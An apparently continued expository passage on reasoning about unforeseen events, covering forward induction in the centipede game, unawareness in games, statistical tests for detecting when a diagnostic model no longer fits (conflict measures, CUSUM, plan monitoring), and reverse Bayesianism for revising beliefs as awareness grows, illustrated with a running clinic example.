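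In the centipede game, Bob has seen every move, so he only needs to predict what Ann will do next. Sequential equilibrium requires him to expect her to follow her equilibrium strategy from here on, whatever she has just done. *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria* (Reny, 1992) proposes a weaker requirement because this one is hard to justify at points that players can reach only by violating it. Independent slips are plausible for a clerk who sometimes presses the wrong key, but they are a poor model of the surgeons, who will misreport again tomorrow for the same reason as today.

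### Forward induction

In forward induction, a player assumes for as long as possible that an unexpected move was deliberate, and tries to infer what the other player was thinking. *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) studies a formal version called "rationality and common strong belief of rationality". A player strongly believes something if they keep believing it until the evidence rules it out.

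Bob can make sense of Ann's pass by supposing that she thought he would probably pass too and planned to take at move 3. On this explanation, she misjudged him but is still rational, so he should take now. Trembles lead to the same choice, but they can differ from forward induction in the case of the urgent appointment. If a doctor gains by booking urgently only when the patient has cancer, forward induction points to cancer, whereas trembles leave k open.

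The method assumes that the other player has a reason for her move and that Bob knows her payoffs well enough to find it. It doesn't help with a move that no belief could justify. For example, if Bob passed at move 4, he would give up one unit for certain.

### Players who may be irrational

The designer can also build irrational players into the model from the start. Suppose 5 percent of the people in Ann's position are altruists who always pass. If every rational Ann took at move 1, a pass would prove that Ann was an altruist, and Bob would pass to get 6. But then a rational Ann would do better to pass and take at move 3. In equilibrium, rational Anns pass about 10.5 percent of the time, so 15 percent of all Anns pass, including the altruists. A third of those who pass are altruists, which makes Bob indifferent between taking and passing. Rational Anns are also indifferent at move 1 because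 Bob passes a third of the time.

The altruists therefore triple their effect, because others find it worthwhile to imitate them. Bayes' rule also works at every move, since no move has probability zero. However, the designer has to list the kinds of irrational player and the share of players who are of each kind. If Ann passes for a reason that is not on the list, Bob will count her pass as evidence of altruism, much as the clinic's procedure treated a painkiller's effects as signs of cancer.

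Rosenthal would skip the types and treat the other player's choices like chance events. He asked people to imagine choosing between a sure sum and a gamble on a stranger. If they gambled, the stranger would decide whether both got nothing or the chooser got $1 million and the stranger $1. Even when he described the stranger as very sensible, people were willing to settle for a sure sum of less than $1 million, because they did not quite trust the stranger to act in his own interest when he had only a dollar to gain.

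To illustrate, Rosenthal gives the better of two choices a probability of 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the difference in expected utility. Costly mistakes are thus rarer than cheap ones. Applied to Ann and Bob, with each trusting his or her own later choices, the rule gives these figures:

| Move | Value of taking | Value of passing | Probability of taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Bob) | 6 | 5 | 0.90 |
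| 3 (Ann) | 4 | 3.3 | 0.78 |
| 2 (Bob) | 4 | 3.66 | 0.64 |
| 1 (Ann) | 2 | 2.09 | 0.46 |

A 10 percent doubt about the last move grows as the reasoning works back to the first, where it is large enough that Ann does better to pass. This method is still backward induction and maximizes expected utility, so a classical decision procedure could carry it out. But the 0.4 is arbitrary, and Rosenthal admits that his approach has a major gap because it offers no general way to find such probabilities.

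### How people play the game

*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reported the first experiment, which used a growing pile of money, and found that first movers did not take immediately. McKelvey and Palfrey explained this with a model in which players believe there is a small chance their opponent is an altruist. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* used a fixed total, so passing only moved money from one player to the other. People still frequently failed to take at the first move, so altruism is unlikely to explain all of the passing.

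Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, had 192 people play six different games of six moves each. When they moved in turn, the average game ended at stage 3.86, on a scale where 1 means the first player takes at once and 7 means nobody takes. Backward induction predicts stage 1 in all six games. When the participants instead chose in advance at which of their turns to take, if any, the average rose to 4.00. The difference is small but statistically significant, and standard game theory predicts no difference.

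Hu and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which the least sophisticated players choose at random and every other player believes the others are less sophisticated than she is. A random player takes at her first opportunity half the time when she moves in turn, but only a quarter of the time when she picks one of four plans in advance. The model correctly predicted the direction of the difference but not its size, since the effect was no larger in the three games chosen to produce a large one than in the other three.

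These results are strong evidence against a procedure that assumes either common knowledge of rationality or trembles too rare to matter. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022) reports that raising the stakes does not make people play as backward induction predicts either. The results are less useful for deciding whether altruists, costly mistakes or limited sophistication explain the passing, because all three make it fairly common. They also do not show that the participants were irrational, since passing can be the best response to people who often pass. In a 2009 study by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij, chess players tended to take early against one another but passed more against opponents who did not play chess.

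The experiments also provide little evidence about beliefs after a move of probability zero. Someone who expects other people to pass is not surprised when they do, and every participant could see all the available moves.

### Moves that a player does not know about

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) studies games in which a player may not know that a move exists. For instance, a consumer may not realize that she can lodge a complaint, or an army may not know about the enemy's new weapon.

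In their simplest game, Ann can stop, which gives each player 1, or continue. If she continues, Bob can go left, which gives her 0 and him 2, or right, which gives her 2 and him 3. If Ann doesn't know that Bob can go right, she expects 0 from continuing, so she stops. Once she learns that he can, she expects him to go right because he prefers 3 to 2. Continuing is now worth 2 to her, so she continues, although her preferences and her reasoning haven't changed.

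Ann's doubt about Bob's awareness can have the same effect as her own ignorance. Suppose both know about the move, but Ann thinks there is a probability p that Bob does not. Continuing is then worth 2 × (1 − p) to her, so she stops if p is above one half.

A single game tree cannot describe all this. Halpern and Rêgo use one tree for the modeler and another for each game that some player might take to be the real one. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. In their generalized version, a player has a separate strategy for each game she might believe she is playing, and each strategy must be a best response within its game. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists by treating the Ann who knows about the move and the Ann who doesn't as two players in one larger, ordinary game. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly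 Unaware Players* (Rêgo and Halpern, 2007) extends sequential equilibrium in a similar way.

The equilibrium does not link Ann's strategy before a discovery to her strategy afterward. This is realistic, because she cannot prepare for discovering a move she has never thought of. In an ordinary game, by contrast, a strategy is a complete plan made in advance, as Savage's theory also requires.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's family of state spaces, which described the buyer and the owner of the firm, also applies to several players who reason about one another. In Schipper's account, the states a person considers possible never have a richer vocabulary than the true state. If her vocabulary lacks a move, she cannot think that anyone else knows about it. Halpern and Rêgo impose a similar condition, so if Ann has never thought of Bob going right, she assumes that he hasn't thought of it either.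 A procedure with a move missing from its model will therefore underestimate any opponent who knows about that move.

Playing the game may or may not correct this. If Ann continues for some other reason and Bob goes right, she learns of the move by seeing it. If she always stops, nothing contradicts her picture of the game, and she never finds out. In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2022) mentions an equilibrium concept he developed for games with unawareness, in which play results from this kind of learning and discovery.

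Ann may also suspect that Bob has a move she cannot describe. Halpern and Rêgo represent this as a "virtual" move and have her assign it her best guess of the payoffs, much as a chess program scores a position it has no time to analyze further. An army might make peace overtures, for example, because it suspects the enemy has an unknown weapon. These guesses are as hard to justify as the clinic's numbers for "something else". Ann has to guess her own payoff to judge whether she would welcome the move, and Bob's to judge whether he would make it.

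## Detecting that the model no longer fits

The clinic's procedure recommends a treatment for every patient, even those whose disease is not on its list. But its calculation also produces a number that could serve as a warning. Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the findings, summed over ulcer and cancer. That total is 0.0029, so under the model only about 3 patients in 1,000 should show this pattern. A doctor who saw that figure next to the recommendation might ask whether the patient has something else.

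A program that follows a process over time can apply the same check to each new observation. Dietterich uses the negative logarithm of the observation's probability under the model as an anomaly score, so less probable observations score higher.

### Rare results and surprising results

A low probability doesn't show that anything is wrong. If an examination records 20 independent findings, each present in half of all patients, every patient's combination has a probability of about one in a million. Laskey points out in *Conflict and Surprise* (1991) that a probability can only be low relative to the probabilities of the other possible combinations.

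In 1948 Warren Weaver proposed an index for separating surprising events from merely rare ones, which Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2000) describe in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*. It divides the expected probability of the result by the probability of the result that occurred:

surprise = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / pᵢ

If the clinic's examination had about 345 equally common results, each would have a probability of 0.0029 and an index of 1, which means it is not surprising. If 99.71 percent of patients had the same normal result and the other 0.29 percent all had the same abnormal one, the abnormal result would have an index of about 343. J. D. F. Habbema's 1976 index instead adds up the probabilities of all results that are no more probable than the one observed, which gives 1 in the first case and 0.0029 in the second. Habbema suggested giving a case extra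 attention when this sum falls below a threshold set between 1 and 10 percent.

The clinic's model is only an approximation, and results that nobody observed can be relevant to whether it is still acceptable. A strict Bayesian may object that such results should not affect what we conclude from the one we did observe, but Laskey answers that this principle applies to the model a person truly believes.

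Even a surprising result may come from a listed disease. When the clinic's designer added "something else" to her list, its probability ranged from 1 to 78 percent, depending on how well she assumed unlisted causes would explain the findings. The probability of the findings under the listed diseases was 0.0029 each time, so that figure cannot distinguish a rare case from a missing cause. Laskey points out that anyone who knew the probability of the findings under the unlisted causes would already have built a better model.

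### Conflict between findings

Builders of diagnostic software looked for a substitute for the missing number. They often used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with arrows for direct influences and a table of probabilities for each variable. Habbema's index is impractical for a large network because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of findings. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a measure that a program can get almost for free from its usual calculations:

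conf(x, y) = log₂ (P(x) × P(y) / P(x and y))

The findings of a single disease tend to occur together, so their joint probability should be higher than if they were unrelated, and the measure should be negative. A positive value means that the findings fit together worse than unrelated ones would.

The clinic's pattern might consist of two findings that are independent among patients with the same disease. The table shows two ways they could produce the familiar figures.

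| | Findings that point to different diseases | Findings that both point to cancer |
|---|---|---|
| First finding, under ulcer / cancer | 0.5 / 0.025 | 0.02 / 0.1 |
| Second finding, under ulcer / cancer | 0.002 / 0.8 | 0.05 / 0.2 |
| Both findings, under ulcer / cancer | 0.001 / 0.02 | 0.001 / 0.02 |
| Both findings, in the whole model | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| Both findings, if they were unrelated | 0.037 | 0.0018 |
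| Conflict | 3.7 | −0.7 |

Bayes' rule gives cancer a probability of 0.69 in both columns, but only the left one contains a conflict. The measure therefore provides information that neither the diagnosis nor the figure of 0.0029 does. It can also miss the problem. If half of the patients who take the painkiller show the pattern in the right column, the side effect is again the most probable cause, but the measure raises no alarm.

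Laskey worked out how high a value should cause concern. If the model is right, the measure reaches a value K with a probability of at most 2⁻ᴷ, because every combination that reaches K is at least 2ᴷ times as probable under independence as in the model. The probabilities of these combinations under independence add up to at most 1, so their probabilities in the model add up to at most 2⁻ᴷ. The clinic's 3.7 would occur in at most 8 percent of patients whom the model covers. Values just above zero are very weak evidence that the model is wrong. In one of Laskey's examples, a correct model produces them 55 percent of the time.

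Laskey calls the assumption of independence a "straw model" because nobody believes it and it is used only for comparison. A designer who has an idea of how her own model might fail can choose a different straw model. In *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction*, Kim and Valtorta (1995) wanted to address what they call the brittleness problem, which arises, for example, when somebody uses a system for classifying the earth's minerals on a rock from the moon. Their straw model keeps the links between diseases and findings but leaves out background factors such as age and sex. For one combination of findings in an invented cancer network, Jensen's measure is −0.8 and theirs is 0.5, which they count as a conflict that Jensen's measure missed. But by Laskey's theorem, a correct model could produce a value this high in up to 70 percent of cases, so the result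 is only weak evidence that the model doesn't fit.

Jensen and colleagues had a more convincing result with MUNIN, a large network for diagnosing muscle and nerve diseases. They asked its builder for a complete set of normal findings for one muscle. The findings produced a conflict of 23.3, which a correct model would produce less than once in ten million cases. They traced the conflict to one part of the network, and the builder realized he had given them 200 microvolts for a reading that should have been 540. With the corrected value, the conflict was −1.5. This is a single case, and the fault was in the data. Jensen and colleagues say that a model cannot show whether the data are flawed or the case is one it does not cover, so somebody has to investigate.

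They did find a way to recognize some rare cases. In their example, a neighbor tells Mr. Holmes that his burglar alarm has gone off, but a seismometer in the house, which should register a burglar's footsteps or an earthquake, shows nothing. The conflict is 4.5. A flood could have set off the alarm, and it has a prior of only 0.001 in an extended version of the network. A hypothesis H explains a conflict away if

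log₂ (P(H | findings) / P(H)) > conf(findings)

For the flood, the left side is 5.6, so this may be a rare case that the model covers. Holmes looks out of the window and sees heavy rain, and the probability of a flood rises to 0.84. In the clinic, the findings raise the probability of cancer from 0.1 to 0.69, so the left side is only 2.8, less than the conflict of 3.7. Cancer therefore does not explain the conflict away, and neither does ulcer, which has become less probable. The program can alert the doctor that something may be missing, but it cannot suggest the painkiller, because it can test only hypotheses in the network.

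Dietterich describes a similar problem with more than 500 automatic weather stations in Africa. An improbable combination of temperature and humidity suggests a broken sensor but does not show which one. His program also compares each reading with the same sensor's recent readings and with neighboring stations to infer which sensor is probably at fault. This works because broken sensors are among the explanations the program considers. He graded the methods available to autonomous systems a B for detecting anomalies but only a D for explaining them.

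### The cumulative sum test

Some faults are invisible in any single case. Williamson and colleagues simulated 1,000 doctors taking a test of their medical skills and compared the results with several faulty models. When they left one skill out of the model, the average of Weaver's index revealed the fault with only 100 doctors. When they kept the skill but gave it moderately wrong probabilities, the index didn't reveal the fault even with all 1,000. Another index revealed it once there were 500 doctors, but only for one of the five patients in the test.

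If the designer knows roughly what kind of change to look for, she can use a more sensitive method. Say the clinic's ulcer drug normally fails in 5 percent of patients and she wants to know if the rate doubles. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, updates a score after each patient:

new score = max(0, old score + log(P₁(x) / P₀(x)))

x is the patient's result, P₀(x) is its probability at the old failure rate, and P₁(x) is its probability at the new one. With natural logarithms, a failure adds 0.69 to the score and a success subtracts 0.05. The score tends to fall when the failure rate is 5 percent and rise when it is 10 percent. The program raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The minimum of 0 prevents a long run of successes from delaying a later alarm.

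*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that a threshold of h gives an average of at least e to the power h cases between false alarms. If the clinic accepts one false alarm per 10,000 cases, a threshold of log 10,000, or 9.21, is therefore high enough. After the change, the average rise per case is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, the same measure that determined how quickly the misspecified drug trial became certain. Dividing the threshold by the rise gives the approximate delay:

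delay ≈ log γ / D(P₁‖P₀)

where γ is the average number of cases between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives this as the limiting behavior for large γ. For a failure rate that rises from 5 to 10 percent, the divergence is 0.0207, so detection takes about 450 cases. If the rate rises to 20 percent and the designer has set the test for that, the divergence is 0.140 and the delay about 66 cases. The smaller change does more damage before anyone detects it, with about 22 extra failures compared with 10.

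These delays are somewhat high, because a threshold of 9.21 makes false alarms much rarer than one per 10,000 cases. If the designer lowers the threshold until false alarms occur that often, she can expect to detect the changes after roughly 200 and 40 cases. By the formula, the delay grows with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms, so reducing them from one per 10,000 cases to one per million increases the delay by only half.

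A cleverer analysis of the same results would not detect a change sooner in the worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no procedure can have the shortest expected delay for every possible time of the change. In 1971 Lorden therefore proposed comparing procedures by their worst-case delay, and he showed that Page's test approaches the best possible by that standard as γ grows. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states the stronger result that Page's test has the smallest worst-case average delay of all tests with the same average time between false alarms.

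The test can also detect some of the failures described in earlier sections. When the referring surgeons began to misreport their findings, the cancer rate among their patients with this pattern fell from 69 to 18 percent. If the clinic records what it finds in each operation, a test designed to detect a fall of this size would need only about 17 of these patients.

The test is optimal only if the designer sets it for the change that actually occurs. If she sets it for 10 percent and the failure rate rises to 7 percent, the score still tends to fall slightly, because the results fit a rate of 5 percent better than one of 10 percent. An alarm then comes only when chance produces an unusual run of failures.

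### Checking whether a plan will still work

A robot carrying out a plan needs to know whether the remaining steps will still achieve the goal. Around 1970, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. A program called STRIPS made its plans, and another called PLANEX supervised them. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains that actions might fail and sensors might be inaccurate. Making a new plan after every step would have solved many of these problems but taken too much computation.

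They instead stored each plan in a "triangle table". For every step, the table lists the conditions that must be true and shows whether the starting situation or an earlier step provides them. PLANEX can use it to find what the rest of the plan needs but does not itself bring about, which Fikes and colleagues call a kernel. These are the main conditions in the kernels of a plan to fetch a box from room 2:

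| Remaining plan | What must be true now |
|---|---|
| Go to room 2, then push the box to room 1 | The robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and a door connects the rooms |
| Push the box to room 1 | The robot and the box are in room 2, and a door connects the rooms |
| Nothing | The box is in room 1 |

After each action, PLANEX checks the kernels backward from the goal and continues from the first one that is true. If somebody has already brought the box to room 1, the robot stops. If the robot failed to get through the door, it tries again. If somebody has moved the box to room 3, which has no door to room 1, no kernel is true and STRIPS has to make a new plan. PLANEX can also substitute other rooms and objects for those in the original plan. For example, a robot that finds a door locked may be able to reach the same room through another door.

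HOMER, the submersible that Fox and Krause used to illustrate autonomous decisions, works in a similar way. *A basic agent* (Vere and Bickmore, 1990) describes HOMER as having partial knowledge of a simulated "Seaworld" and a vocabulary of about 800 English words. *TouringMachines* (Ferguson, 1992) explains that HOMER's planner attaches conditions to each goal and checks them constantly while planning and acting. This allows HOMER to notice that the ship in its path has upset the plan.

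The ship was unexpected, but HOMER's model could describe it, so it was not an unforeseen event. Lecture slides on the system, *Vere & Bickmore*, list boats, icebergs, mines and a patrolling submarine among the contents of Seaworld. HOMER could identify such objects when it met them and had an action for planning collision-free routes. Its success shows that a program can respond to a familiar kind of object in a new place, which is useful but easier than responding to something its designers never thought of.

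Other planners of the period had the same restriction. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) assumes that new information reaches the planner already stated in the planner's own vocabulary. Ferguson mentions that replanning programs usually need complete and correct information about every possible unexpected event.

### Changes that raise no alarm

All of these methods check quantities that somebody chose in advance, so they miss any change that leaves those quantities the same, however harmful it is.

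For example, the clinic might switch to a cheaper version of its ulcer drug that slowly damages the kidneys. The drug still fails to heal 5 percent of ulcers, patients' initial findings are as probable as before, and every condition for carrying out the treatment still holds. The monitored results therefore have the same distribution before and after the switch, and the divergence between the two distributions is zero. The formula for the delay divides by this divergence, so monitoring more patients will not reveal the switch.

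The best reply is to monitor the harm itself. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes tracking a model's expected loss and raising an alarm when it rises too far above its normal level. The designer then does not have to predict what will go wrong, because she can detect that patients are doing worse whether the cause is a new disease, a bad batch of drugs or misreporting surgeons. She can also ignore changes that do no harm. If the clinic had recorded its patients' general health a year after treatment, it could have detected the kidney damage.

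This is an improvement, but somebody also has to define the loss, and the clinic had defined it as ulcers that failed to heal. The outcomes may also arrive late or not at all. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) addresses this by tracking disagreement between models on new cases, and gives a guarantee under certain assumptions about how conditions change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes another method, by Amoukou and colleagues, which trains a program to predict the error and uses its estimate in place of the true error. A program trained on patients taking the old drug would have no basis for predicting kidney damage from the new one.

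A broad measure such as general health covers more kinds of harm, but it makes each of them harder to detect. If 10 percent of the clinic's patients would be in poor health after a year anyway, and the kidney damage raises this to 11 percent, the cumulative sum test will typically need thousands of patients to detect the increase, and the clinic has to follow each of them for a year.

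## Revising the model after an unforeseen event

A doctor at the clinic looks into one of the program's alarms and finds that the patient's painkiller is irritating his stomach and that he has neither an ulcer nor cancer. The clinic wants to add this side effect to its list, but it can't do so using Bayes' rule.

Earlier, when the designer added the side effect, she scaled the other two priors down in proportion. Economists have worked out the assumptions a person must accept for this scaling to be right, and philosophers have found cases where it is wrong.

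### Refinement and expansion

Awareness can grow in two ways. Refinement splits a possibility a person already had in mind, and expansion adds one that is incompatible with all the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the example of someone deciding whether to see a film. She knows it will be either French or German and either a thriller or a comedy, which makes four combinations. If she realizes that the language may be easy or hard to follow, each combination splits in two. If she realizes instead that the film could be a drama, she keeps the four old combinations and adds two more.

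Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive both kinds of growth from a person's options and their outcomes. In their model, a state specifies the outcome that each option would have. If the clinic has two treatments, surgery and drugs, and each either cures a patient or does not, there are four states: both treatments would cure him, only surgery would, only drugs would, or neither would. Discovering a third possible outcome, such as a cure that dulls the sense of taste, is an expansion. It raises the number of states from four to nine, because each treatment can now have any of three outcomes. Discovering a third treatment instead is a refinement, because it splits each of the four states according to whether the new treatment would work, making eight.

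Karni and Vierø also cover discoveries that add nothing to the list of conceivable states. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but did not realize that the bowls could contribute to the fever. In the model, they gave this connection a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

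### Reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø's rule is to keep the ratios between the old probabilities. For any two old states s and t that had positive probabilities,

P⁺(s) / P⁺(t) = P(s) / P(t)

where P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it. If a discovery splits s into several states, P⁺(s) is their total. After a refinement, the pieces of the old states still cover every possibility, so their totals must add up to 1 and each old state keeps the probability it had. After an expansion, the new states take some share x of the probability, and the rule multiplies every old probability by 1 − x.

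The name "reverse Bayesianism" comes from running Bayes' rule backward. When evidence rules out a state, Bayes' rule divides that state's probability among the remaining states in proportion to what they already have. When a new state is added, reverse Bayesianism takes probability from the existing states in the same proportion. If the clinic's doctor adds the side effect and then learns that a patient takes no painkillers, Bayes' rule returns the probabilities of ulcer and cancer to 0.9 and 0.1.

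The rule follows from axioms about preferences. A person must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility both before and after the discovery. Two further axioms link her old preferences to her new ones after an expansion. She must rank lotteries over the old outcomes as she did before, and if two options differ only in the old states, her preference between them must remain what it was when she considered only those states. For refinements, a similar axiom requires her to treat the pieces of a split state, taken together, as she treated the original state. Karni and Vierø prove that she satisfies the axioms exactly when she maximizes expected utility before and after, with the same utilities for the old outcomes and the same ratios between the old probabilities.

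A pair of bets shows why the ratio of the two probabilities stays the same. The designer's priors are 0.9 for an ulcer and 0.1 for cancer, so she is indifferent between a bet that pays 1 unit of utility if the patient has an ulcer and one that pays 9 units if he has cancer. Neither bet pays anything if he has the side effect, so she must still be indifferent after she learns of this new state. That is only possible if she still considers an ulcer nine times as probable as cancer.

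The axiom about lotteries has some experimental support. In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) mentions a 2017 experiment in which he and Ma could not reject it. But the participants became aware only of additional lottery outcomes, and someone who discovers a possibility that changes her whole outlook may well react differently.

### The share left open

Under reverse Bayesianism, the clinic's priors become 0.9 × (1 − x) for ulcer, 0.1 × (1 − x) for cancer and x for the side effect. After the usual findings, the probability of cancer is

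0.002 × (1 − x) / (0.0029 × (1 − x) + 0.5x)

If one patient in 1,000 has the side effect, the probability of cancer is 0.59 and the procedure selects surgery. If five in 1,000 have it, the probability is 0.37 and the procedure selects drugs. The treatment changes when x passes the earlier threshold of about 0.0022. The rule allows any value of x, so somebody has to supply the number that determines the treatment.

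Karni and Vierø acknowledge that this may look like a serious limitation, but reply that standard Bayesian theory does not determine the prior either. In both cases, the missing probability has to come from the person's own preferences, for example from the bets she would accept.

This is a fair defense of the theory, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to run the procedure unattended. The designer can take her time choosing the original priors and consult her records, but she cannot choose x until she learns of the side effect, and by then a patient may be waiting for treatment. A program that follows the rule will preserve the 9 to 1 ratio but cannot determine whether to operate without x. As with "something else", though, a rough bound may be enough, such as knowing that at least one patient in 100 has the side effect.

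### The other tenant and the other coin

Philosophers have tried to turn reverse Bayesianism into a general rule for rational belief. In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) argues against this with two examples.

You are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. Someone is singing in the shower. You assign a probability of 0.5 to it being Bob and 0.5 to it being the landlord. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also assign 0.5 to "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

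If all the ratios between the old probabilities stay fixed, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable. But the other tenant is a tenant too, so they can stay equal only if he has a probability of zero. This means you could never suspect him, even after thinking of him.

Applying the rule only to possibilities that exclude each other doesn't solve the problem. The landlord and "a tenant" exclude each other and cover every case, so each stays at 0.5. The landlord and Bob also exclude each other, so Bob stays at 0.5 too, which leaves a probability of zero for the other tenant.

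Steele and Stefánsson's more careful version keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities only if the new one is irrelevant to the comparison, for example because it is incompatible with both. If the other tenant is the one singing, neither Bob nor the landlord is, so the ratio between Bob and the landlord stays fixed. But the other tenant is still a tenant, so the ratio between "a tenant" and the landlord can change. The new probabilities might be 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant. This seems sensible, because a second tenant makes it more likely that a tenant is singing.

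Suppose you believe that the tails side of a fair ten-pence coin always shows a lion, so you give "heads" and "lion" 0.5 each. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and the lion, just as the other tenant was incompatible with the landlord and Bob. The careful rule therefore keeps heads and lion equal, which would again give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. But a fair coin would then land tails 60 percent of the time. Heads should stay at 0.5, so Stonehenge's probability should come entirely from the lion's.

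| Possibility | Before | Reasonable probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant | not considered | 0.2 |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Stonehenge | not considered | 0.2 |

The old probabilities and the logical relations are the same in both examples, but the right answers differ. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule can produce both answers, so getting them right requires some knowledge of coins and flats.

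Karni and Vierø's formulas give the right answer in both cases if we treat the other tenant as an expansion and Stonehenge as a refinement of tails, but somebody has to classify the discovery before the formulas apply. Mahtani points out that the other tenant is an expansion relative to the landlord and Bob but a refinement relative to the landlord and "a tenant".

In the clinic, the classification can decide the treatment. If the painkiller went on sale after the designer collected her records, none of the patients in them had the side effect. The discovery is then like the other tenant, and the decision depends on x. But if the painkiller is an old one and doctors have always recorded its side effect as "ulcer", the discovery is like Stonehenge. The prior of 0.9 for ulcer and the 0.001 chance of the findings given ulcer already include these patients. Cancer therefore still has a probability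 of 0.69 after the findings, and operating is still better than drugs if the clinic knows nothing else about the patient. The program's tables don't show which case is true, so someone has to find out how the doctors kept the records.

### Discoveries that are also evidence

Steele and Stefánsson offer counterexamples of another kind, in which thinking of a new possibility changes how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. The possibility of an affair now seems less likely relative to the possibility that they are just good friends, even though you have seen nothing new.

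The same thing can happen with a refinement. The person who was deciding about the film knows that the cinema's owner is simple-minded. Once she realizes that films differ in how difficult their language is, she expects easy language. She associates easy language with thrillers, so she now considers a thriller more likely relative to a comedy.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the person should already have expected a thriller and is just correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she was missing a step in the argument until she thought of language difficulty. Defenders can also say that "they are having an affair" means something different once the party is a possibility, so the rule never required the ratio to stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and it does seem to empty the rule of content, because if every discovery changes what the old possibilities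 mean, there are no old ratios left to preserve.

The most promising reply treats the discovery and what the person learns from it as separate steps. She first adds the party to her list by reverse Bayesianism, then changes her probabilities in light of the discovery. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be odd, spontaneous learning, since no new evidence arrives between the two. Mahtani adds that if the first step gives the new possibility a probability of zero, Bayes' rule cannot raise it in the second.

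Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also uses two stages but divides them differently. A person first revises her set of possibilities and then extends her beliefs to the new set. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. In the clinic, this would mean deciding whether "ulcer" in the old records included the side effect before doing any arithmetic.

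Mahtani argues that people have attitudes toward possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose the singer shouts that he and Bob are both tenants. If this is your first visit and the place looks like shared accommodation, you will be mildly surprised. If you have stayed in the flat many times and nobody has mentioned another tenant, you will be astonished. Since you had not thought of another tenant in either case, the difference must come from something you already believed. On this view, many apparent cases of unawareness are ordinary learning from a prior that the person could not have written down. A good doctor may have background beliefs of this kind, which the clinic's program lacks because it has only the numbers in its tables.

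In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson also rejects a special rule for expansion, but she does so to defend standard Bayesianism. In her example, someone receives a wrapped book and thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems. Because the book could be something else, a standard Bayesian must also give a probability to "neither". Every discovery is then a refinement. When the recipient thinks of short stories, for example, she splits "neither" into short stories and everything else, and the probabilities of novels and poems stay the same.

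This depends on a catch-all, which many philosophers consider impossible to assess. De Canson replies that a person can have good evidence about it without knowing what it contains. Someone who receives a book from a lover of experimental literature may be confident that it is neither a novel nor poetry, with no idea which of those two is more likely. This is a useful correction, but in the clinic it only moves the problem back to when the designer sets the priors. Even if the designer had given "something else" a prior of 0.02, somebody would still have to choose how much of that to assign to the side effect.

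### Whether the old probabilities deserve trust

Reverse Bayesianism assumes that a person's old probabilities are still worth preserving after she discovers that her list of possibilities was incomplete. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, doubts that rationality requires this. If you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics, you might give a probability of one third each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, classical liberals and ordoliberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions one quarter, because you would have done so if you had known about them from the start. This raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from one third to one half, but reverse Bayesianism requires it to stay the same.

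Pettigrew then checks whether the usual arguments for Bayes' rule also support a rule for growing awareness. One argument treats updating as a plan in which a person decides, before the evidence arrives, what she will believe after each possible observation. Planning to use Bayes' rule has the highest expected utility, because it leads to the best decisions on average. To calculate that average, she needs to know which observation she would make in each state she has listed. Those states cannot specify which new ideas she will have, because she would then have thought of them already. She therefore cannot calculate the expected utility of a plan for new ideas, so the argument does not constrain how she responds to them.

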